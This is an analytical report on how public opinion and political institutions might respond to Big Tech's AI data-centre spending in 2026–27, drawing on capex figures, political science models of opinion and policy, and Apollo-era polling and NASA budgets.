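# Public support for frontier AI spending: what polls and past megaprojects suggest about backlash

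## What is being forecast, and how large is the spending?

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models, along with the companies and computing power behind them. Training and running these models requires data centres, which are buildings full of computers. The largest centres use as much electricity as a city. Companies build them with capital spending, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Four American companies, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent), account for most of this spending.

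Those four raised their plans for 2026 by roughly $80 to $100 billion during the year. Over the same months, opposition to data centres rose sharply, in polls and in disputes over particular sites, but the companies did not slow down. Public opinion may have little influence on private firms, or its influence may be delayed, because elections, lawsuits and hearings over electricity prices can take a year or more. Some of the causation probably also runs the other way, since every new site gives more people a data centre to object to. These explanations are compatible, but they point to different forecasts for 2027 and beyond.

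### How much the companies are spending

The most direct evidence is guidance, a company's estimate to investors of what it will spend over the year. In late October 2026, Amazon repeated a figure of about $220 billion, and Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, gave about $170 billion for the calendar year, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). Meta narrowed its range to between $135 billion and $145 billion, according to Gerut's *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026). Alphabet raised its range to between $195 billion and $205 billion in July, as Sophia and Cai reported for Reuters in *Google increases capex forecast again after cloud-driven quarterly beat*, and kept that range in October. The January figures below come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), an investor's running tally.

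| Company | Guidance for 2026, given in January | Guidance for 2026, given in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | about $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Chang (2026) calculates in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* that the October total is nearly three times what the four companies spent two years earlier. The total also looks attainable. Fitzgerald calculated that the companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. To reach the total, they need to spend $205 to $225 billion in the last quarter, and they spent just over $210 billion in the quarter before.

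Amazon and Alphabet have both told investors to expect another large rise in 2027, without giving a number. The investment bank Jefferies put the analysts' consensus for the four companies' 2027 capital spending at $1.04 trillion in a note of November 5, which the Chinese financial site 金融界 covered in *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). Christopher Wood, a columnist at the same bank, disagrees and thinks the spending race may peak in 2026, or at least pause. Wood may be right, but most revisions during 2026 were upward. The hedge fund Bridgewater had forecast a 2026 total of around $650 billion for the four companies, which now looks far too low.

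Published totals differ mainly because they cover different companies. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports up to $828 billion for five technology companies in 2026. Melissa Otto of S&P Global, whom Gerut cites, put the technology sector's infrastructure spending at $404 billion for 2025, $790 billion for 2026 and $1.2 trillion for 2027. The research firm TrendForce added Oracle and four Chinese companies to the usual four and forecast $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). The four-company total is the most useful for a question about American opinion because each company publishes its own figure, so anyone can check the sum.

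### The comparison with Apollo and the Manhattan Project

Dollar totals from different decades compare badly, so economists often divide a project's cost by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, did this for two American programmes. In its peak year the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took 0.4% of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion in 2025. NASA, the space agency, took about 0.8% at the height of Apollo, equivalent to $244 billion. Those figures imply the GDP that Berg and Ho used, and the AI share follows from it:

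- Implied GDP: $244 billion ÷ 0.008 = $30.5 trillion
- Low end of AI guidance: $720 billion ÷ $30.5 trillion = 2.36%
- High end of AI guidance: $740 billion ÷ $30.5 trillion = 2.43%

By this calculation, the four companies are spending about three times NASA's peak share of GDP and six times the Manhattan Project's. But the GDP figure is from mid-2025. If the economy has grown 5% in dollar terms since then, the AI share is about 2.3%.

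TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026) adjusts only for inflation and puts the entire Manhattan Project at roughly $36 billion in today's money. That is less than a third of the $122 billion that Berg and Ho's GDP-share method yields for a single year. Both numbers are defensible. The inflation-adjusted figure estimates what the same goods would cost now, while the share of GDP measures how much of the country's output the project absorbed. The share of GDP is the better measure for judging what a public will put up with, because the economy of the 1940s was so much smaller.

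The AI figure is still not directly comparable, because company guidance is worldwide and some of the data centres are in Europe and Asia. Many of the chips come from Taiwan, so not all the money spent on a site in Texas goes into American production. Some of the spending is also unrelated to AI. Amazon buys warehouses and delivery equipment as well as servers, and in the third quarter its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion, or 65%. (Fitzgerald gives 73%, which does not match those two figures.) Taking the other 35% out of Amazon's guidance for the year removes $77 billion and lowers the four-company share from 2.4% to a little over 2.1%. AWS also runs plenty of non-AI computing, so the true AI share is lower still.

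Other differences have the opposite effect. NASA's budget covered salaries and running costs, which capital spending leaves out, and it also covered the agency's work outside Apollo. The four-company total omits Oracle and the many smaller firms that rent out computing power. It also excludes some of the four companies' commitments. Meta, for example, holds a 20% stake in data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the buildings once they open. Meta's partners bear most of that cost.

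Nobody has published a figure that isolates American AI spending. NASA's peak share is worth $244 billion, one third of $730 billion, the middle of the October range. Two thirds of the companies' spending could therefore be foreign or unrelated to AI, and the rest would still match Apollo at its height. It is safe to say that American AI spending exceeds Apollo's peak, but not that it is three times as large.

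### Private money, public decisions

Taxes paid for Apollo, and Congress voted on NASA's budget every year, so members who thought the public had lost interest in the Moon could move to cut it. The AI build-out has no such budget, because private investors and the companies supply most of the money. Increasingly, the companies have to raise it. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion of cash while the company spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares in the same quarter. Amazon's cash flow after capital spending went from a surplus of $14.8 billion to a deficit of $42.4 billion within a year. Lenders and shareholders are the main people who can refuse to pay for next year's data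 centres, and their doubts are a separate risk from the public's.

The public is still involved in this spending, and most people probably feel it through their electricity bills. State commissions set the rates that most American utilities charge. When a utility builds power plants and lines to serve a data centre, the commission decides how much of the cost other households and businesses pay. Ohio's commission ruled in July 2025 that large new data centres served by one utility must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less.

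Counties and cities decide what a company may build on a site, which gives them influence over more spending than the cost of the building alone. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, and 35% on the data centres themselves. A zoning board rules only on the building, but the company needs the building to house the servers.

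Tax breaks matter more for the equipment. Many states exempt servers from sales tax, and counties often reduce the property tax on a site. Alphabet estimates in its accounts that servers last about six years, so a company that keeps a site running will want the exemption each time it replaces them. A legislature that turns against data centres can repeal the exemption between purchases.

The federal government can offer land and credit. The Department of Energy has opened several of its sites to AI data centres. In November 2025 it also lent $1 billion to the power company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's output. If a crash in AI investment threatened the wider economy, a government rescue would be the largest form of public help. The idea is already politically sensitive. When OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah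 Friar, spoke in November 2025 of a government "backstop" for AI financing, the reaction was bad enough that she disowned the idea the same day.

These powers affect where companies build, how fast and at what price, but they don't give voters a say over total spending. Whether their combined effects limit that total is an open question.

### Five things that "public support" can mean

People use "public support" for several different things, and a forecast can go wrong by measuring one of them and predicting another.

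Polls usually measure approval, which is whether someone likes or favours something. For example, a person who tells an interviewer that a data centre would be good for the county approves of it.

Legitimacy is the public's acceptance that those who decide on a project have the right to do so, and it can survive disapproval of the project. A resident who spoke against rezoning land for a data centre and lost may still think the county board reached its decision fairly. Legitimacy can also suffer when people don't object to the project itself. In many of these disputes, local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements with the developer, which angers people who would not have minded the building.

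Acquiescence means putting up with a programme without supporting it. A ratepayer who complains about a higher bill but pays it and goes to no hearings is acquiescing. Large projects can continue for years with only acquiescence from the public, and it may look the same as opposition in a poll.

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, regardless of which side they take. For example, AI has low salience for a voter who firmly believes it is moving too fast but chooses a senator based on grocery prices. A candidate can ignore AI without losing that person's vote.

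Backlash is organised opposition that has practical consequences, through votes, permits, laws, lawsuits or boycotts. Unfavourable poll answers have no such consequences until someone acts on them. In August 2025, for example, residents of Tucson, Arizona, packed public meetings about a large data centre called Project Blue, and the city council then voted unanimously against annexing the site.

### Outcomes a forecaster could predict

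A forecast of backlash can be scored only if it names an outcome, a date and a source for checking the result. Several outcomes would qualify here.

Poll levels are the easiest to track, provided the same pollster repeats the same wording. Local bans are also countable, and many are moratoriums, which are temporary legal halts to approving or building something. State and national laws have clear signing dates, but counting them isn't enough, because some would help the industry. For example, preemption, a national law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules, would be a defeat for many opponents of data centres.

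Cancelled projects are harder to interpret. Developers sometimes propose more sites than they mean to build, and they may withdraw an application because of local anger, a missing power line or a better offer in another county. The last candidate is total capital spending, which the companies report every quarter, so anyone could check a forecast such as "The four companies will together spend less in 2028 than in 2027."

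One of these outcomes can happen without the others. After the Tucson vote, the developer carried on with Project Blue outside the city limits, so opponents won locally but most of the investment survived. Permanently cancelling a $10 billion data centre would be a major victory for its neighbours, but it would remove only 1.4% of what the four companies are spending in 2026. Even dozens of local defeats might reduce the total very little.

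Total spending can also fall for reasons other than public opposition. Microsoft lowered its 2026 guidance by $5 billion in October because of delays in capacity that other firms were due to deliver. Blocked permits can cause such delays, but so can a shortage of transformers or a slow contractor, and the spending figure alone doesn't show which was responsible. Anyone forecasting the effect of a backlash on spending needs a way to separate it from these other causes and from a loss of confidence among investors.

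Such forecasts usually start with a reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar to the current one. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. In an invented example, if ten earlier projects faced majority disapproval and governments cancelled two of them, the base rate would be 20%. A forecaster would start there, then adjust up or down for whatever is unusual about AI.

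Choosing the reference class is the hard part. If it has only three cases, judging one outcome differently can move the base rate by 33 percentage points. A larger class gives a more stable rate but includes cases that are less like AI. The choice also depends on the outcome being forecast. The natural comparison for local bans is other disputed facilities, such as power plants and pipelines. For total spending, it is earlier booms in private investment, such as railways in the nineteenth century and fibre-optic cable in the 1990s. Apollo, the example people usually think of first, fits best with programmes that a legislature funds each year, but most AI funding does not come that way.

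## How does public opinion reach a spending programme?

Public opinion can influence what spending officials approve, and spending can in turn change what people tell pollsters. Political scientists have studied both effects for decades, but mostly in public budgets, so not all of their results apply to private spending on AI.

### The thermostatic model

A thermostat calls for heat when a room is colder than the chosen temperature and stops once the room is warm enough. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, argued that the public treats government spending in a similar way, and wrote the idea as an equation:

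R = P* − P

P* is the level of spending the public prefers, and P is the actual level. R, the relative preference, is P* minus P, or how much more or less spending people want than they are getting. Polls on spending usually measure R. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, people say whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on something, and a sensible answer depends on how much it already spends.

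Suppose 100 people have fixed views on what a programme should cost each year. Twenty of them prefer $10 billion, thirty prefer $20 billion, thirty prefer $30 billion and twenty prefer $40 billion. The median, P*, is $25 billion. The government then raises actual spending in two steps.

| Actual spending (P) | Answer "too little" | Answer "too much" | Net support for more | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
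| $15 billion | 80 | 20 | +60 | +$10 billion |
| $25 billion | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| $35 billion | 20 | 80 | −60 | −$10 billion |

Support for more spending falls from 80% to 20%, although nobody's preferred level has changed. A headline about collapsing support would accurately describe R but not P*.

Wlezien tested the model on American data from 1977 to 1991. No survey measured P* directly, so for defence he used the public's dislike of the Soviet Union as a stand-in. With that dislike held constant, a 1% rise in defence appropriations (the money Congress approves, adjusted for inflation) lowered net support for more defence spending by 2.7 percentage points. His estimates also imply that the public wanted the defence budget to grow by about 4.3% a year. Growth at that rate would have left net support unchanged, while a 10% rise would have lowered it by about 15 points.

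The reaction to social spending was much weaker. A 1% rise across five areas (cities, education, the environment, health and welfare) lowered net support by only 0.18 points, and people mostly didn't react to the budget for any one of them. Wlezien's explanation was that people have less information about social spending, since the defence budget gets far more news coverage than the education budget. The model also worked poorly for space exploration, which is a reason to be cautious about applying it to Apollo. The defence result is strong, but it rests on 15 annual observations.

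Later work supports the emphasis on news. Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, the guests on the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), found that television and newspaper coverage gives a good signal of where national policy is heading, and that the public as a whole responds to it. But the public's preferred level of spending, P*, can also change. Wlezien and Soroka point out in *Trends in Public Support for Welfare Spending* (2019) that American welfare spending has grown over the years while support for more of it has stayed fairly flat. If the thermostat was working, something else must have raised P* at the same time.

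The model may not fit every issue. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues apply it only to partisan issues. They use a different model for cultural shifts, where changing values produce a long trend in opinion. If AI is a cultural issue in this sense, opinion could keep moving in one direction whatever the companies spend.

### What carries over to private spending

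The thermostat model applies only if people have a rough idea of how much of something they want and notice when the amount changes. Both can be true even when the government isn't paying. Someone who is content with two data centres in the county may well object to a tenth. The model therefore predicts that fewer people will accept another data centre during a building boom, even if nobody thinks worse of AI than before. If fewer people said that AI was good for society, that would be better evidence that P* itself had dropped, because their answers depend less on how much companies have already built.

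The size of the effect does not carry over to AI spending. The four largest companies' spending has nearly tripled in two years, and multiplying that increase by Wlezien's defence coefficient gives a drop of more than 500 points on a scale from +100 to −100. He estimated the coefficient from ordinary annual budget changes that the public had heard about. Few people follow what Amazon tells its investors. Most people are more likely to notice a construction site or a higher electricity bill, and both can appear a year or more after the company commits the money.

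The larger difference is that a company's board doesn't answer to voters. When the public wants less defence spending, elected officials can cut the budget, and the demand for cuts then fades. They don't do this reliably. American preferences became more conservative through the 1970s and more liberal through the 1980s, which Wlezien took as a sign that policymakers were only partly following them. If AI spending keeps rising and nobody responds to public opposition, R becomes more negative every year, and the opposition has to work through the permits, electricity rates and tax breaks that governments control.

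Regulation fits the original model better because government supplies it. If Congress passed a strict AI law, the share of people wanting more regulation should fall, even among those who still worry about AI. A preemption law that overrode state rules and put little in their place should raise that share.

### The issue-attention cycle

The thermostat concerns which side people take. Anthony Downs, an economist, was interested in how long they go on caring. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he described a cycle with five stages:

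1. Before the public notices, a bad situation already exists, but only specialists and the people it harms pay attention.
2. A striking event alarms the public, which is also optimistic that society can fix the problem quickly. Simonpoli (2023) gives the murder of George Floyd and the Russian bombing of Ukraine as examples of such events.
3. People realise what a solution would cost, and that it would mean sacrifices for large groups, perhaps including themselves.
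4. Interest declines, because some people are discouraged, others are bored, and another issue is usually entering its second stage.
5. The issue settles into a long period of low attention with occasional revivals. Agencies and laws from the second stage often survive into the fifth.

Public attention to a problem can fall even when no one has solved it and people haven't changed their minds. A forecaster who tracks only news coverage could easily mistake that fall for a change in opinion.

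Downs thought an issue was likely to go through the whole cycle if most people suffered much less from the problem than a minority did, the arrangements that caused it benefited a majority or a powerful few, and it wasn't exciting enough to hold an audience. Data centres meet the first two conditions, at least while the complaints are about noise and farmland. Higher electricity bills would weaken the first, because they reach households far from any site. AI as a whole probably doesn't meet the third, since journalists keep getting new models and incidents to write about. Downs expected the environment to hold attention longer than most issues, partly because the public could blame pollution on a small group of rich and powerful villains, a description that fits AI companies rather well.

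### Quiet politics and the choice of venue

Businesses tend to have more influence over policy when few voters care about the issue. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, compares how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulate hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of its managers. Managers' organisations mostly got the rules they wanted, under governments of the left and the right. Few voters cared about takeover law, so politicians had little to gain from learning it and relied on the managers' expertise. Executive pay was harder for business to control, because it angered voters and gave politicians a reason to overrule the experts.

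E. E. Schattschneider had suggested before Culpepper's book that business groups tend to beat ordinary citizens when a conflict is narrow and few people can see it, as Gilens and Page recount in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). In data centre politics, the less visible decisions include the terms of a utility's contract with a large customer and the renewal of a sales-tax exemption for servers. A rezoning hearing is much more visible because the neighbours know the site and can attend.

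Opponents who keep losing in one institution can take the issue to another. This idea is central to Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), which defines a venue as any institution with the authority to decide an issue. Venues differ in who sits on them and which arguments count. A state utility commission hears evidence about costs and reliability, usually from lawyers and engineers, while a town council hears about noise, water and property values from people who vote for its members. So opponents often have to redefine the issue as they move it, for example from economic growth to the character of a town. Nuclear power was one of the book's main cases.

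This helps explain why policy can barely change for years and then change a great deal. *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, which summarises this line of work, observes that the same institutions produce many small adjustments and some radical changes. While a few specialists control an issue, they make small changes to policy. Once a new definition of the issue attracts outsiders, the specialists can lose control quickly.

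Companies can also change which government decides, as the developer of Project Blue did by building outside Tucson's city limits. Federal preemption would move the dispute from the states to Washington.

### How often policy follows the majority

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, studied whether policy moved in the same direction as changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. Gilens (2012), in *Affluence and Influence*, illustrates this method with the example of checking whether spending on space exploration declines when support for that spending declines. Research of this kind found that policy moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. Roughly half the changes might match by chance even if opinion had no effect, so two-thirds is a real but moderate result. Page and Shapiro found the closest match for large, stable changes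 of opinion on salient issues.

A match between public opinion and policy doesn't prove that the public caused the policy, since richer people or lobbyists may have wanted the same thing. Gilens and Page tried to separate these influences. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in federal policy, and recorded whether the government adopted the change within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among middle-income people and among affluent people, defined as those at the 90th percentile of income. They also counted the powerful interest groups for and against it.

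The preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted what the government did when considered separately. When Gilens and Page put all three into one model, the coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while those for the affluent (0.81 to 0.76) and interest groups (0.59 to 0.56) changed little. With the other two groups' preferences held neutral, the government adopted about 18% of proposals that a fifth of the affluent favoured and about 45% of those that four-fifths favoured. The adoption rate stayed near 30% regardless of how many average citizens were in favour.

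Critics have mostly attacked the comparison between the middle and the affluent, because the two groups want such similar things. *When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) re-examined the same 1,779 proposals and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6% of them. Of the 185 on which they disagreed, the affluent got their way on 98 (53%) and the middle on 87, a difference small enough to be chance. The affluent had a somewhat clearer advantage in getting new policies adopted. Policies that the affluent favoured and the middle opposed were adopted 37% of the time, compared with 26% when the positions were reversed.

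Enns (2026) raises a more technical objection in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, aimed first at Gilens's earlier analyses. To find out whose view counts, those analyses kept only the proposals on which income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. This selection can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern holds within each of two groups of data but disappears when they are combined.

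An invented example with four proposals shows how:

| Who is keener on the proposal | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| The rich | 20% | 40% |
| The rich | 60% | 50% |
| The poor | 40% | 20% |
| The poor | 80% | 30% |

In each pair, more support from the poor goes with a higher chance of adoption. But a straight line fitted through all four is exactly flat, as if the poor had no influence.

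Enns then simulated 1,000 datasets in which rich and poor had equal influence and analysed them with Gilens's method. The typical estimated effect was −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the rich, almost the same as Gilens's real results of 0.02 and 0.46. This doesn't show that the two groups are equally influential. When Enns gave all the influence to one group in further simulations, the corrected method still found influence for both, because their preferences are so closely correlated. He also argues that the combined model in the 2014 paper depends heavily on an uncertain correction for measurement error. On his reading, the data can't be used to determine which income group policymakers listen to.

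When Enns treats the public as a single group, public opinion predicts policy about as well as business groups' positions do (the coefficients are 3.11 and 2.37, and the difference is not statistically significant). But the public includes the affluent, and the model can't remove their influence, so it is weaker evidence for the average voter's power than it looks.

Enns made an earlier version of this criticism in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), arguing that middle-income and affluent people tend to rank policies in the same order, which leaves less room for unequal representation than people thought. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that getting the policy you want is different from having influence over it. The distinction matters for democracy, but a forecaster can often ignore it. If middle-income and affluent people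 both dislike data centres, it makes little difference to the forecast which group a legislator listens to.

Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires …"?*, asked Enns whether the political conclusion had really changed, since he found it hard to believe that influence doesn't rise steeply among the very rich. Enns agreed on that point. The 90th percentile was a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, so results for that group are little guide to the influence of billionaires or Microsoft. Both sides of the dispute find that organised business has an independent effect, which is the result most relevant to AI companies. They may underestimate this effect, since pollsters rarely ask about narrow benefits such as tax breaks for one or two firms, and Gilens and Page note that their data under-represent these as a result.

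The argument over income has overshadowed what may be their most useful finding for AI, that policy is hard to change even when most people want the change. When a narrow majority of the public wanted a change, it happened about 30% of the time, and when 80% wanted it, about 43% of the time. Opponents of AI spending who need a new federal law therefore face poor odds even with most of the country behind them. Zoning is different because the developer is often the one asking for a change, and if the council does nothing, the project isn't built. The figures come from federal policy and may not apply to a county, but the difficulty of changing policy should help opponents there and hurt them in Congress.

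### What each theory predicts if AI spending keeps growing

Analysts expect the four companies to spend about $1 trillion in 2027. If they do, the theories imply different things:

| Theory | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Fewer people accept further building, especially where they can see it; the fall eases if building slows or governments restrict it | Support for more building holds steady through a well-publicised boom |
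| Issue-attention cycle | National attention peaks and then fades, even as building continues | AI still ranks high among voters' concerns after several years |
| Quiet politics | Companies keep winning on obscure tax and electricity rules, and lose when these become public fights | Companies lose often on rules that few voters have heard of |
| Venue shifting | Opponents concentrate on councils and other sympathetic bodies; companies seek preemption or move sites | Both sides stay in the same venues after repeated defeats |
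| Studies of responsiveness | Policy follows large, lasting changes of opinion on salient issues, slowly and incompletely | Large, lasting majorities get prompt federal action, or get nothing at any level |

The first two predictions can both come true. People could like the build-out less every year while thinking about it less often. Polls would show falling support, but this would do the companies little harm. Most people would acquiesce, and the remaining decisions would move back to settings that get little public attention, where business tends to get its way.

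Continued building makes that outcome less likely, because each new site starts the cycle again among a new set of neighbours. A company that builds in fifty counties could face fifty local cycles, at different stages, long after national attention has faded. If companies expand existing sites instead, they will alarm fewer new neighbours for the same amount of spending.

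## How popular was Apollo, and what kept it funded?

President John F. Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. NASA's Apollo programme made the first landing in July 1969 and five more by December 1972. In most polls from the 1960s, more Americans opposed the spending than favoured it, although many people now remember Apollo as something the whole country wanted. Congress kept funding it until astronauts had landed, which suggests that a very large technical programme can continue without public enthusiasm.

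### What Americans told pollsters

*Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) collects polls from the whole space age. Throughout the 1960s, 45 to 60% of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space.

In the same month as Kennedy's speech, Gallup told people that a Moon landing would cost an estimated $40 billion, or about $225 per person, and asked whether they would like to see the money spent that way (National Research Council, *Pathways to Exploration*, 2014). 33% said yes and 58% said no (Pessimists Archive, *Most Americans Opposed the Moon Landing*, 2025). The later results below come from Gallup, Monmouth University (2015) and a review of the old polls in *The New Atlantis*.

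| Poll | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, May 1961 | Spend $40 billion to send a man to the Moon? | 33% | 58% |
| Gallup, 1964 | Go all out to beat the Russians to the Moon? | 26% | 66% ("not too important") |
| Gallup, 1965 | Do everything possible, regardless of cost, to be first? | 39% | – |
| Harris, 1967 | Is the space programme worth $4 billion a year? | 34% | 54% |
| Harris, 1967 | Land an astronaut on the Moon? (no price given) | 43% | 46% |
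| Harris, April 1970 | Was the landing worth $4 billion a year for nine years? | 39% | 56% |

Launius found two majorities favourable to Apollo. In October 1965, more than half the public favoured government spending to send astronauts to the Moon, the only time in the decade that they did. In July 1969, the month of the first landing, 53% said that Apollo had been worth its cost. With a typical sample of 1,000 people, 53% is barely distinguishable from an even split. Within days of the landing, Gallup asked about setting money aside to send an astronaut to Mars, and 53% were against it.

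The Moon was also a low priority. When a 1965 survey asked people to name the government's three most important tasks, 4% picked reaching the Moon before Russia. Harris asked that year about other uses for the $4 billion, and 51 to 58% preferred each alternative, including desalinating seawater. These results came in a good year for NASA, as the same Harris survey was one of the few in which supporters of the space programme outnumbered opponents.

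### Why the polls seem to contradict each other

Launius also writes that about 80% of the public has favoured the "status quo" in space funding since 1965, apart from a dip in the early 1970s. That is hard to reconcile with the 45 to 60% who said "too much", or with figures he gives a few lines later. In the summer of 1965, a third of the public wanted to cut the space budget and 16% wanted to raise it, which leaves at most 51% for keeping it the same. By early 1969, the figures were 40% and 14%, leaving at most 46%. Even counting those who wanted more money as supporters of the status quo, the totals are at most 67% and 60%.

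Launius doesn't identify the question behind the 80%, but he warns that answers about funding are extremely sensitive to wording. The figure may include people who wanted only a small change. A 2006 Gallup question for the Space Foundation, an advocacy group, offered "slightly increased" and "slightly decreased" as answers. Gallup also told people beforehand that NASA took less than 1% of the federal budget, about $58 a year for the average citizen. Someone who thinks NASA gets a bit too much would be close to the status quo on that scale, but would answer "too much" in a survey with three options.

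The same answers can also produce opposite headlines. In July 1999, 18% of Gallup's respondents wanted to increase spending on the space programme, 45% to keep it the same, 26% to reduce it and 8% to end it. Because the 45% can be counted with either side, a newspaper could report that 63% wanted to maintain or increase spending, or that 79% did not want to increase it.

Mentioning the cost makes a larger difference. *Billions and Billions?* (Welch, 2004) reports that 53% of Americans favoured "a new U.S. space program to send astronauts to the moon" in December 2003. When Gallup asked about "the U.S. government spending billions of dollars" to send them, support was 22 points lower, at 31%. The second wording also mentions the government, so the cost may not explain the whole difference. Monmouth found a smaller gap among a single group of respondents in 2014, when 51% called increased spending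 on the space programme a good investment and 42% favoured allocating billions of dollars to send astronauts to places like the Moon and Mars.

Most of the 1960s poll questions included a price, and the one in Gallup's first question was much too high. Apollo eventually cost $25.8 billion, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. The polls therefore probably understate Apollo's popularity. But even when a 1967 question about the landing gave no price, slightly more people opposed it than supported it. The public was roughly divided about going to the Moon and clearly against paying the prices quoted in the polls.

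### Approval rose after the spending stopped

In 1979, ten years after the landing, 41% of Americans said the space programme had brought enough benefits to justify its costs. That share rose to 47% in 1994, 55% in 1999, 58% in 2009 and a record 64% in Gallup (2019). In an Ipsos poll in April 2026, just after NASA launched Artemis II, 62% said the benefits of sending humans into space were worth the costs, and 34% said they were not (Edwards-Levy, *Would you go to the moon?*).

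Some of the 25-point rise from 1970 to 2019 could come from the wording of the questions. The 39% from 1970, where writers often start this trend, comes from a Harris poll that asked about the Moon landing and named its price, while Gallup asked about the whole space programme without naming a price. The rise from 41% in 1979 is safer evidence because the 1979 and 2019 questions were much more alike. Views of the landing itself improved faster. Scientific American's *Exploring Space Can Unite the U.S* cites polls in which 47% thought the landing was worth the cost in 1979 and 77% did in 1989.

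Kennedy had expected something like this. In a recording from September 1963 (JFK Library, 2011), he told James Webb, NASA's administrator, that the country was in "mid-journey", when everybody asks why they are making the trip, and that people might be glad of it at the end. He was right, but most of the rise in approval came after the last Apollo astronauts had come home, too late to help fund the program.

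### Did the budget follow opinion?

The table sets the money Congress approved for NASA beside polls from the same years. Fiscal years then began in the previous July.

| Fiscal year | NASA appropriation | Opinion during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | $1.0 billion | 58% against spending $40 billion on a landing |
| 1962 | $1.7 billion | |
| 1963 | $3.7 billion | |
| 1964 | $5.1 billion | |
| 1965 | $5.25 billion | |
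| 1966 | $5.2 billion | Majority for paying to send astronauts to the Moon |
| 1967 | $5.0 billion | 33% think it important to get there before Russia |
| 1968 | $4.6 billion | |
| 1969 | $4.0 billion | 40% want to cut the space budget, 14% to raise it |
| 1970 | $3.7 billion | 53% say Apollo was worth it in July, 39% in April |

Public opinion clearly did not lead the rise in funding. Congress increased NASA's budget more than fivefold in four years, starting when most people opposed the project. The first increase came almost immediately. Apollo Explorer's *Funding* shows that Apollo's own share for fiscal 1962 rose from $29.5 million in the original request to $160 million in the final appropriation.

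The timing of the decline in funding doesn't match the changes in public opinion. According to *The New Demographics of Space* (Michaud, 1986), the share of Americans who wanted the country to do less in space grew quickly during 1966 and 1967. The appropriation had already stopped rising by then. Enthusiasm jumped in late 1968, when Apollo 8 carried astronauts around the Moon, but Congress cut the budget again.

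NASA had also planned for much of the decline. Designing and testing rockets and spacecraft costs more than flying them, so such a project normally spends most before its main missions. The Planetary Society dates the peak of Apollo spending to 1966, three years before the landing. Webb had told Kennedy in 1963 that NASA needed strong support in 1964 and 1965 to "get over the hump", after which spending would drop. Much of the fall from 1966 to 1969 therefore reflected completed work rather than a defeat for NASA.

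NASA did not get the full budgets it requested in the later 1960s, and in 1970 it cancelled the last three planned landings, Apollo 18, 19 and 20. Most of the cuts fell on work planned for after the first landing, and the public had never been keen to fund that work.

Evidence from later decades is mixed. The Space Review's *Having their Moon Pies and eating them, too* compares NASA's budget from 1973 to 2008 with public tolerance for space spending, as measured by the General Social Survey. The correlation with the inflation-adjusted budget was 0.33, rising to 0.52 with a two-year lag for Congress to react. The correlations with NASA's share of the federal budget were negative, −0.73 and −0.45. Opinion and budgets both drifted over these decades, and two drifting series can correlate without either affecting the other. Dreier (2018), of the Planetary Society, thinks public opinion does not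 strongly influence investment in space, and the Apollo years fit that view better than the alternative.

Opinion didn't reliably follow the budget either. Under Wlezien's thermostatic model, fewer people should have said NASA was getting "too much" as Congress cut its budget. Instead, the share who said so reached 61% in 1974, when NASA's appropriation was about 40% below its peak even before adjusting for inflation. The share then fell to 39% by 1980, which may have been a delayed response to the cuts, although The New Atlantis suggests that *Star Wars* could also have helped. Most people had little idea what NASA was spending. According to Launius, the average guess in 1997 was 20% of the federal budget, when the true figure was about 1%. That may be why the model worked so poorly for space.

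### What carried the programme to the Moon

Kennedy backed Apollo mainly to beat the Soviet Union, which had put the first satellite and the first man into orbit. In a White House meeting in November 1962, he told NASA administrator James Webb that "I am not that interested in space" and that only beating the Russians justified the expense. Polls from 1964, 1965 and 1967 show that the public cared less about the race than he did.

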